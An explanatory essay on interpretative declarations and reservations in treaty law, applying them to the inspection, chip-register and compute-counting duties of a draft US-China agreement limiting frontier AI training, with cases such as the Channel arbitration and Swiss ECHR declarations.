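# Interpretative declarations at treaty ratification and verification duties in a frontier AI agreement

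## What an interpretative declaration is, and where AI agreements stand

An interpretative declaration is a formal statement in which a state says what it understands a treaty, or part of one, to mean. The state makes the declaration alone, usually when it joins the treaty, and the treaty's wording does not change. Governments have attached such declarations to treaties on human rights, the sea and weapons, often where negotiators had chosen a phrase that each government could accept and interpret in its own way.

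An agreement to limit the training of the most capable AI systems would probably contain many such phrases, particularly in its rules on inspection and disclosure. Each party would want to inspect the others' data centres closely while keeping its own military and commercial secrets. No binding agreement of this sort exists. Both treaty law and past experience bear on whether declarations could let states join one while recording different readings of its inspection rules, since the same question has come up with nuclear, chemical and missile treaties.

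### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators bargain over a treaty's text, adopt it and then authenticate it, which fixes one version as definitive. After that, a state that wants different wording has to seek an amendment, and the other parties can refuse or ask for changes of their own.

The next step is signature, which for most major treaties does not yet commit the state to perform. It shows that the state intends to proceed, and in the meantime obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its core aims. The government then seeks domestic approval. In the United States, the President sends the treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Once the treaty is approved, the state ratifies it by delivering a document recording its consent to the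 depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and circulates notices about it. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede, which has the same effect in a single step. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, or when another condition set in the text is met.

A state can file a statement about the treaty when it signs, but ratification is a more natural time to do so. By then the legislature has debated the text and raised its concerns, and the state can send the statement to the depositary with its instrument of ratification.

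### Reservations, declarations and understandings

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how treaties work, defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, whatever its name, that a state makes when joining a treaty and that purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. The Convention does not define an interpretative declaration.

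The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that works on codifying international law for the United Nations, began work on this gap in 1993. Its members thought the existing conventions were ambiguous about how to tell reservations from interpretative declarations, according to *Reservations to treaties*, the Commission's summary of the project. They appointed Alain Pellet as special rapporteur in 1994 and agreed in 1995 to leave the Vienna rules unchanged and write guidance to supplement them, which they finished in 2011. The Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), defines an interpretative declaration as a unilateral statement by which a state "purports to specify or clarify the meaning or scope" of a treaty or some of its provisions.

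The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child shows the difference between an interpretative declaration and a reservation. It defines a child as a human being under eighteen but leaves open when childhood begins. When Argentina ratified it in 1990, it declared that the word "child" covers everyone from the moment of conception. The United Kingdom ratified a year later and declared that it read the Convention as applying only after a live birth. Both states became parties to the same text without having to agree on this point. Britain also filed a reservation, since withdrawn, that kept its right to apply its immigration and nationality laws as it thought necessary. Unlike the live-birth declaration, which interpreted the text, the reservation reduced Britain's obligations regardless of what the text meant.

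The legal effect a state intends determines whether its statement is a reservation or an interpretative declaration. The label is only a clue, and some statements are hard to classify. A conditional interpretative declaration is a hybrid in which a state makes its consent to the treaty depend on its own reading of it. The rules for reservations apply to such declarations, since the state is in effect refusing to join on any other terms.

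Reservations and interpretative declarations also differ in timing. If a state makes a reservation when signing a treaty that still needs ratification, it normally has to confirm the reservation in writing when it ratifies. After ratification, it can make a new reservation only if the treaty allows late ones or no other contracting party opposes it. The definition of an ordinary interpretative declaration contains no such time limit, so a state can file one years later, when it has learned from a dispute which phrase matters.

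In a treaty between two states, a statement that seeks to change a provision is an offer to renegotiate, and the Commission did not count it as a reservation. An interpretative declaration works much as it does in a larger treaty. If the other state accepts it, the shared reading becomes an authentic interpretation, meaning one that both parties have adopted. These two-party rules matter for AI because the most likely early agreements are between the United States and China.

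When the US Senate consents to a treaty, it can attach conditions and comments to its resolution. One that explains how the United States reads a provision is usually called an "understanding". For example, when the Senate consented to the UN Convention against Torture, it attached an understanding that an act counts as torture only if the person committing it specifically intends to cause severe pain or suffering. In American practice, "declaration" often means something else, such as a statement of policy or a note on how the treaty will operate in American courts. Some of those notes fall outside the Guide, which excludes statements about how a state will carry out a treaty at home, provided that they do not affect its rights and duties towards the other parties.

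None of this guidance is binding. The UN General Assembly only took note of the Guide in 2013 and encouraged states to circulate it. The Vienna Convention does bind its parties, and China has been one since 1997, with a reservation to the article on settling certain disputes. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified. The State Department still regards many of the Convention's provisions as customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. If the two countries disagreed about the status of a statement on an AI treaty, their lawyers would have to argue from custom and the treaty itself, with the Guide as persuasive authority.

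### Why states use them

The simplest reason to use a declaration is that it leaves the agreed text unchanged after negotiations have closed. If one party reopens a phrase, every other party has an excuse to reopen another, and an agreement that took years to negotiate can collapse.

Governments also use declarations to answer critics at home. Legislators may fear, for example, that a duty to admit inspectors will expose unrelated weapons work. Negotiators may see no chance of getting an explicit exception but believe that the text already protects such work. A declaration puts that belief on the international record, which reassures sceptical legislators more than a minister's statement in committee would.

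A declaration cannot impose the state's reading on the other parties, but it tells them before the first inspection how the state means to act, while they can still respond in writing. A state that later limits access in line with its declaration is harder to accuse of inventing an excuse on the day. However, a declaration also invites rejection, and a reading that several parties have rejected in writing may be weaker than one that nobody raised.

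### Where US-China AI diplomacy stands

Diplomacy in 2026 has not come close to a treaty. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The same summit produced a phrase about "strategic stability". Liu compared the official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the two governments meant different things by the phrase, with Washington presenting a package of deals and Beijing presenting a doctrine. Liu called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

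China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of outcomes, which includes a standing "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced both. It called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use that term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had made clear which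 incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, describing a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' headline that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), roughly conveys how far apart they were. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still carried a note that the next round was due in November.

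The most substantive item to come out of Shenzhen was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the promise covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, but elsewhere described a much narrower commitment that covered only the launch of a "major military operation". In a treaty, a party that held to the narrower version could say so in a declaration and the other could reply, but here there is only an interview. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

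Interpretative declarations would not help with any of these arrangements as they stand. Ratification is consent to a legal obligation, and a non-binding arrangement creates none, so it has no ratification stage and no instrument of ratification to which a state could attach a declaration. Each government can publish its own account of what it agreed, as both do, and can contradict the other's. But the rules on how to notify such a statement, how to answer it and how it affects the text's meaning apply to treaties, not to non-binding arrangements.

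An agreement can be binding without a ratification stage. Many binding agreements take effect on signature, and American presidents conclude a large number of them without the Senate's two-thirds vote. A state could still file an interpretative declaration to an AI agreement made that way, but there would be no Senate resolution of consent, which is where American understandings usually appear.

### The draft agreement

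There is no negotiated text to work from, so examples have to come from a proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions, published a full draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt them does not exist, and they propose a staged route that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures. The incident channel of September 2026 is at most one of these early measures.

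The United States and China would lead the agreement and aim to bring in nearly every other state. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would sit at the top. It could admit other members but is intended to stay small, so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change. The Coalition Technical Body, below the Council, would act as inspectorate and technical secretariat.

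The central limits are on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps that a run consumes:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by coalition authorities |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | Prohibited |

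These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the Strict Threshold. A separate rule bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An H100 working at half its rated speed on eight-bit numbers performs about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in about two years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule easily but would struggle to carry out a prohibited run unnoticed.

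The rest of the agreement depends on verification. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips in the monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that could make small training runs more powerful, and states would verify those restrictions through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The authors want each party to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", and they list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of verification. Two governments could agree on the need to verify compliance and prevent leaks, yet still disagree about what an inspector may see.

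The thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect, so a party that dislikes a number can press for a new one. But the draft has no article on reservations or interpretative declarations to guide a party that reads a phrase differently from other parties. This omission does not prohibit either one. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation to a treaty that has no rule on reservations, as long as the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and no general rule stops a state from declaring how it reads a text.

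Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such an agreement might end, assumes a cap on training compute much like the one in the draft, with the NATO countries and China as parties, and asks what should have to happen before the cap rises. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke also argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that restricts its sovereignty too much. This reasoning applies to declarations too, since a legislature that cannot record its own reading of an inspection duty may well find the agreement too restrictive before the state has joined.

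Citing the United Nations' 2011 Guide, Finke treats the conditions for raising the cap as a kind of "treaty reservation provision", a term the paper applies to any possibility of modifying a treaty after its entry into force. In the Guide, a reservation is one state's statement, made on joining, about what the treaty will require of that state. A condition for raising the cap is part of the agreed text and changes the limit for everyone, so it is not a reservation in the Guide's sense. A party that had ratified without a reservation could file one in year five to train larger models only if the treaty allowed late reservations or none of the other contracting parties opposed it.

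## Inspection and disclosure duties that parties could read differently

When a phrase in the draft agreement's verification articles is unclear, a broad reading usually gives inspectors better evidence but exposes more of the host's secrets. Article X increases this exposure because it requires the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate, to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China without filtering. A laboratory in either country that opens its code to an inspector therefore has to assume that the other country's government will learn what the inspector recorded.

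Scher and colleagues left many details to annexes, which negotiators would have to finish. Finishing them would close some of the gaps, but others might remain.

### Training data and model checkpoints

Article IV requires a party to send the Technical Body a report before starting any training run above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The report must contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The party must also give the Technical Body's staff "supervised access to all data", with logging suited to the data's sensitivity and protection against copying. Staff can review the material at the training facility or through "secure mechanisms" that the Technical Body has approved.

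A government that wants thorough inspection could take this to mean that staff may open any file while a host official watches. Staff could then notice something nobody had thought to test for, such as text generated by an undeclared model. They would also see how the developer selects and mixes its data, which is a valuable trade secret, and might come across health records or classified documents. Scher and colleagues wrote the restrictions on access with such material in mind.

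A government that worries more about leaks could read "access" as a right to have tests run on the data. Inspectors would submit tests, the host would run them on a machine that both sides trust, and inspectors would receive only the results. Little would leak, but inspectors would find only what they tested for. The reference to secure mechanisms supports this reading. However, Article IV also requires inspectors to verify that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they could hardly recognise a disguised new technique without reading the code. The narrow reading is therefore easier to defend for data than for code.

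The duty to hand over checkpoints is harder to weaken through interpretation. The party must "provide checkpoints of the model to the CTB upon request", including the final model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Taken literally, the duty means sending the file. The Technical Body (CTB) could then test the model at its own pace and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. It would also hold a copy of the model, which Article X would require it to share with the other government. Models in this range are small by the standards of 2026, but under the agreement they would be the largest that most developers could train.

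A host could reply that "provide" means making the model available inside the training facility, where inspectors can run tests but take nothing away. This protects the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold most of a model's value. It also leaves the host in control of the test machines, so inspectors would need another way to confirm that they were testing the right model. The host could cite the rule that inspectors may not remove data from the training facility. But that rule applies to inspectors, and a party that sends a file itself does not break it. The wording fits a handover better, but it is hard to imagine either leading government accepting one, so this phrase is a likely subject for a declaration.

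### Registers of chip clusters

Article V requires each party to submit a register of its covered chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and to update it at least every 90 days. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are "physically co-located", if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together.

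Suppose two companies each keep twelve H100s in the same building, and the two sets of chips are not connected. If being in one building is enough, the 24 chips form a cluster, and the state must register them and accept monitoring. If a cluster also needs a common operator or a working connection, neither company has a cluster. The broad reading has better support, because the draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip servers "residing in the same building", with no mention of who operates them or whether they are connected. It also makes practical sense, since a technician could connect the two companies' servers fairly quickly.

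The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". An intelligence agency could argue that the serial number of a chip in a secret facility exists but is not available for disclosure. Inspectors would answer that the phrase excuses only missing numbers. With the numbers, inspectors could recognise a chip that later turned up at an unregistered site, but the numbers might also help another government trace how the owner obtained the chip.

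A complete register would also show a rival's military planners where the country's computing power is. It would include sites that have little to do with AI, because the draft counts hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI and gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how they are used. Reports on use would contain model weights and algorithms, which directly benefit a competitor. A list of data centres would not contain these. It could help an adversary target the sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. This suggests that Article V should cause less trouble than Article IV, though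 the comparison with nuclear bases is less reassuring for a facility whose existence is secret.

### Continuous verification and sensitive sites

Under Article VII, parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at their registered clusters. The Technical Body chooses the methods. It may use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, operators' reports of what the chips did, and repeat runs of the reported work.

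"Continuous" could mean that inspectors are on site day and night, or that instruments record without a break and inspectors visit to check them. The second reading would require fewer staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now but too labour-intensive to provide continuous monitoring, and with a limit as low as sixteen H100s, there would be a great many sites to staff. But Scher and colleagues warn that an owner could probably bypass the monitoring technology available today.

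A more consequential disagreement concerns "total chip usage", which could mean how many hours the chips ran or what they computed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. A host could therefore admit inspectors around the clock, refuse their tools, and reveal little more than the number of chips and whether they were switched on. With the right tools, inspectors could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), but they might also learn what a bank or a weapons laboratory was computing.

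For sites that are sensitive for national security, Article VII allows more automated methods and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". It does not specify who decides that a site is sensitive. The host can argue that it should decide, because only it knows what its secrets are. Other parties can argue that the host's view is not final, and this reading fits the text better. The Technical Body coordinates these arrangements and must also weigh how likely a site is to be used for AI, which would be pointless if the host alone decided.

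Neither argument would exempt a site altogether. Scher and colleagues recognise that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but they still consider it necessary to verify that those data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. If the Technical Body cannot get sufficient assurance, Article VII requires the operator to switch the AI hardware off. No reading of this wording would support a state's declaration that its military data centres are exempt.

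### Access to a suspected site

A challenge inspection under Article X needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China, its initial members, could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. The wording of the access duty matters most for the other parties, and for a Council member that agrees to an inspection and then wants to limit it.

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must grant "access to a suspected site" within 24 hours. The state that asked for the inspection will probably expect its team to be in the computer hall by then, examining machines and activity logs. The host could say that it meets the deadline by letting the team through the gate, and that the parties can agree afterwards on which rooms and records the team may see. From outside the hall, inspectors could estimate the power supply and cooling, which indicate how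 much hardware the building could hold, but they could not tell whether anyone had trained a model there. The logs might show this, but they might also reveal unrelated work on codebreaking or weapons design.

The deadline also protects chips better than logs. An operator would struggle to remove thousands of chips in a day, particularly since Article X lets officials search vehicles leaving the site, but could delete logs in minutes. A host that admitted inspectors after 23 hours and gave them access to the logs on the fourth day would comply on its own reading, but the inspectors might find nothing useful.

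The chemical weapons treaty deals with this conflict through managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits. Article X has no comparable procedure. It requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass the Executive Council only what is pertinent. This is hard to reconcile with the duty in the same article to give the United States and China all the information that the Technical Body receives. Having inspectors filter their findings before reporting could resolve this. But if the inspectors are acting for the Technical Body, a requesting government could argue that the body has already received whatever they saw.

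### Why technology does not yet settle the disagreements

These disputes would matter less if inspectors could check a claim without seeing the secret information behind it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by their names, the first relies on people examining a developer's work, the second relies on technical evidence that a particular claim is true, and the third relies on chips and data centres. A government that trusts proofs will naturally read "access" more narrowly than one that trusts its own inspectors. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

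Confidential computing is the most developed tool for the narrow reading of "supervised access". The host encrypts its model or data, and the inspectors encrypt their tests. Only a program that both sides have examined in advance can use this information, and only on specified hardware. The chip runs the program and signs the result, which can be as little as a pass or a fail. Nvidia and Huawei, among others, have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the method with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

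Specialists disagree about how far to trust confidential computing. An article in Lawfare argues that it is "probably enough to get us started", and that companies and safety institutes could use the British approach at scale today. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, is similarly confident that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions of confidential computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says limited use is possible now for less sensitive computations, but the most sensitive ones need serious investment.

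Much of this disagreement is about which attacker to assume. A company in a voluntary evaluation has little reason to break into its own chips, but a government hiding a prohibited training run has a strong reason to, along with physical possession of the chips and an intelligence service to help. The sceptics' standard is the right one for an agreement between the United States and China, so for now each side has grounds to doubt the technology that would make the other's narrow reading acceptable.

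Some verification methods reveal less because they check less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an accounting method in which an operator records what its chips did and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a prohibited run. To check the records, a verifier could repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". They also suggest limiting connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an external link that can deliver text to users but is too slow for the group to join a large distributed training run. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code.

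Scher and Thiergart emphasise that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often stand in for technology that is not ready. This strengthens the case for broad readings in an early agreement, though better tools could weaken it later. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A state that declares today that only human inspectors satisfy Article VII might regret it in five years if better tools are available by then.

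### Counting the size of a training run

Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification technology, distinguishes limits on total operations from limits on operations per second. The draft limits training runs by total operations and clusters mainly by operations per second. With either kind of limit, the parties still have to agree on what to count.

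Developers often train a model on its own outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Only the adjustment changes the model, but generating the attempts also takes computing power.

Suppose a run spends 8 × 10^21 FLOP on updating the model and 3 × 10^21 on generating the outputs on which it then trains:

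| What counts | Total | Consequence under Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and generation | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Ten per cent above the Monitored Threshold, so the party must report the run and obtain approval |
| Updates only | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | Twenty per cent below the threshold, so the party need not report it |

On the first count, the party has to disclose its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, while on the second it does not have to disclose anything.

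Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and gives reinforcement learning and iterative self-play as examples. Both terms name whole procedures, and neither procedure can work without generated attempts. The draft also measures FLOP by the number of operations performed, and the report to the Technical Body must estimate the "total FLOP to be used". These provisions favour counting the computation used to generate attempts as well as the computation used to update parameters.

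A party that wanted to count only parameter updates could answer that generating text does not optimise anything. Article II includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which developers try different training settings, only if they "update parameters". Article VII contrasts "permitted inference" with "prohibited training", and generating outputs is inference. Another definition, of methods used to create frontier models, lists data generation but excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, so each side could cite part of it.

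For this run, the better reading counts both generation and updates, because the two alternate in a single loop and the definition covers the whole process. Counting only updates would also let a developer use a hundred times as much compute on generation as on updates without the generation counting toward the threshold. The developer could not reduce the total by generating text with less precise arithmetic, since the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

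The narrower count becomes more plausible when generation is a separate project. Suppose an existing model generates a large set of training examples, and two later runs both use it. If the runs split the 3 × 10^21 FLOP used for generation equally, each totals 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP and stays below the threshold, but if each must count the full amount, both exceed it. A state that declared only that "generation counts" would not settle how to divide the compute between runs.

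A party could carry out the original run without inspectors watching, because a set of exactly sixteen H100s does not exceed the limit for a covered cluster. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would take about eight days on that hardware. If the party counted only updates and did not say so, the others might never find out. A declaration at ratification would at least warn them that such runs would go unreported. Whether generation counts also matters at the Strict Threshold. A run a hundred times larger would come to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP with generation included, which the draft prohibits, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP without it, which inspectors could approve.

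### Disputes about meaning and disputes about facts

In the counting example, both governments accept the two figures and disagree about whether to add them. Suppose instead that the host reports only 1 × 10^21 FLOP for generation, while inspectors estimate 3 × 10^21 from the electricity the chips used. The host's total is 9 × 10^21, which is below the threshold on either reading. The two sides could agree on what "training run" means and still disagree about whether the host broke the rule.

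Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction between a party that reports its activities falsely and one that reports them honestly but is still breaking the rules. An interpretative declaration can help with the honest party, whose conduct is in the open and whose reading of the duty is what others dispute. It does nothing about a false report. The same phrase in the draft can give rise to either problem:

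| Duty | A dispute about meaning | A dispute about facts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | May staff open files, or only run agreed tests? | Did the run use the data that staff examined? |
| Checkpoints | Must a copy leave the facility? | Is this the model that the run produced? |
| Chip registers | Do unconnected servers in one building form a cluster? | Does the state have other chips that it has not registered? |
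| Continuous verification | Does "usage" include what the chips computed? | Did the chips do the work that the operator reported? |
| Challenge inspection | Does "access" include the logs? | Did the operator delete any logs before the team arrived? |

Settling the facts requires outside evidence, because self-reporting does not replace external verification, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The record would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used. Someone would still have to check whether the work matched the operator's account and complied with the rules. The method does not address hidden clusters.

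The two kinds of dispute are also connected, because how a party reads an access duty determines what evidence inspectors can collect. A host that takes "total chip usage" to mean hours of operation will show that its chips were running for eight days and refuse to show how that time was divided among workloads. Inspectors then cannot establish whether generation used 1 × 10^21 or 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The host has said nothing false and has not disputed the threshold, but its reading of Article VII has made Article IV much harder to enforce.

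Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. A verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, demand more intrusive checks on a particular point, and eventually call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. These steps may not produce a precise figure. If the two sides agreed to count generation but could measure the total only to within ten per cent, a reading of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP would mean a true figure between about 0.99 and 1.21 × 10^22. Because the lower end is just below the threshold, the parties would also need a rule on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

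## When a declaration is really a reservation

A state that wants to keep inspectors out of a room can declare that the treaty, correctly read, gives them no right to enter, or it can announce that it will refuse them entry whatever the treaty requires. The first statement is an interpretative declaration and the second is a reservation. Governments often write statements that could be either. The difference matters because a reservation has to meet conditions that a declaration does not, and a reservation that fails them has no legal effect.

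### The test in the Guide to Practice

A lawyer applying the Guide's test starts with the statement's words, reading them in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and in the light of the treaty, to work out what legal effect its author intended. The statement's title is only an indication of that effect. In *Third report on reservations to treaties*, Pellet (1998) explained that the definition of a reservation combines this intended effect with requirements of form and timing.

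A declaration is really a reservation if the state making it purports to reduce its own duties under the treaty. Because the test concerns what the state purports to do, it can be applied without first settling what those duties are, which is usually the point in dispute. A government that writes "we understand access to mean entry to the site's perimeter" is offering a reading of the treaty, even if a poor one. If it writes instead "we will admit inspectors only as far as the perimeter", it is making a reservation, because it is setting a limit that would apply even if its reading turned out to be wrong.

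Donald McRae, a Canadian international lawyer, made the same distinction in a 1978 article in the British Year Book of International Law, using the terms "mere" and "qualified" interpretative declarations. A state that makes a mere declaration offers its reading and accepts that a tribunal may later reject it. A state that makes a qualified declaration accepts the treaty only on its own reading. McRae treated the qualified kind as a reservation because the state insists on its reading whether or not that reading is correct.

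### Four rules that matter for inspections

A state makes a reservation when it uses a statement on joining a treaty to limit its obligations under the treaty (guideline 1.1.1 of the Guide, Centre for International Law's copy). If a treaty opens all data centres to inspection and a state says it will open only civilian ones, the statement is a reservation even if it is titled "declaration".

Under the Guide, a state makes a reservation when it offers to meet an obligation by different but equivalent means (1.1.2). Suppose a treaty requires visits by inspectors and a state says it will install sealed cameras instead. Its statement is a reservation even if the cameras work just as well, because the treaty requires visits. This rule could apply to many statements about verification, since a host that worries about its secrets will naturally offer a technical substitute for a human visitor. But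 if the treaty let each party choose between visits and cameras, a state that announced its choice would be using an option in the text, and the Guide does not cover such statements (1.5.3).

Conditional interpretative declarations, the Guide's counterpart to McRae's qualified ones, follow the rules for reservations (1.4). It can be hard to tell whether a declaration is conditional. When the US Senate consented to the Convention against Torture, it made its consent "subject to" its understandings. Read literally, the phrase makes American consent depend on those understandings, so the rules for reservations apply to them. But the phrase may only be an instruction to the President to attach the understandings to the ratification. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2552nd meeting* (1998) contains a proposal to interpret declarations in such cases much as lawyers interpret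 treaties, with background materials as a supplement if necessary.

The Guide's exclusion of statements about domestic implementation (1.5.2) covers only those that leave the other parties' position unchanged. For example, a state might announce which ministry will receive inspectors, or that its own officials will escort them. But a statement that inspectors must first obtain a warrant, which a domestic court could refuse, would affect the other parties' position. A later United Nations report quotes the view of Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted rules on treaties for the Commission in 1956, that statements on implementation are not reservations unless they imply "a variation on the substantive terms or effect of the treaty".

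### The Channel arbitration

Britain and France asked a court of arbitration to draw the boundary between their continental shelves, the areas of seabed off their coasts. Under Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, if neighbours could not agree on a boundary, it was a line equidistant from both coasts, unless "special circumstances" justified another one. When France joined the Convention in 1965, it refused to accept an equidistant boundary, unless it had specifically agreed to one, in areas where it considered that special circumstances existed. It named the Bay of Biscay, the Bay of Granville, the Straits of Dover and the North Sea off its coast as such areas. It also set two other conditions, one of which excluded equidistant boundaries where the water was more than 200 metres deep.

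France called these statements reservations. Britain argued that the list of named areas was only an interpretative declaration, since Article 6 already made an exception for special circumstances and France had merely said where it thought the exception applied. In its 1977 decision, *Case Concerning Delimitation of Continental Shelf*, the court agreed that the statement was partly interpretative. But France had accepted the rule only on condition that other states accepted its list, whether or not the list was correct under Article 6. This went beyond interpretation, so the court classified the statement as a reservation.

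The Convention prohibited reservations to its first three articles, and France had attached an interpretative declaration to Article 1 saying that the word "adjacent" ruled out an unlimited extension of the shelf. Britain argued that the 200-metre condition had the same aim and was therefore really a prohibited reservation to Article 1. The court rejected this argument because, whatever France's motive, the condition by its natural meaning applied only to equidistant boundaries under Article 6. A government can therefore make a valid reservation to one article even if it has an obvious political reason to dislike another.

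Britain had refused in 1966 to accept the reservations to Article 6. France argued that Article 6 therefore did not apply between the two countries, and Britain argued that it applied in full. The court held that Article 6 was inapplicable only to the extent of the reservations, and that customary law filled the gap. Customary law led to much the same boundary, so the classification made little practical difference. It would matter more for an inspection duty, because customary law gives no state a general right to enter another's data centres, so nothing would replace an access provision that ceased to apply between two parties.

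### Two Swiss declarations

Switzerland ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974 with two reservations and two interpretative declarations. In *Parliamentary Participation in Treaty-Making, Report on Swiss Law*, Wildhaber (1991) writes that Switzerland considered the declarations equivalent to reservations but apparently avoided calling them that so it would not seem to be attaching four reservations. Wildhaber had represented the Swiss government in the second of the two cases that followed.

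The first case was about an interpreter's fees. The European Convention on Human Rights gives criminal defendants who do not understand the court's language the right to a free interpreter. Switzerland had declared that it did not interpret this as permanently exempting the defendant from the cost. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a German case that the exemption was permanent. That same year, Swiss police arrested Alparslan Temeltasch, a Dutch national of Turkish origin, after finding drugs in his car. A court acquitted him but ordered him to pay costs that included part of the interpreter's fees.

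Temeltasch complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before they could reach the Court. In its May 1982 opinion, the Commission said it would treat a declaration as a reservation if the state presented it as a condition of its consent and intended it to exclude or alter the legal effect of some provisions. It concluded from the declaration's wording, the government's reports and the parliamentary debates that Switzerland had wanted the same effect as a formal reservation. It also found the reservation valid and, by nine votes to two, found no violation. The Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, endorsed the opinion in 1983.

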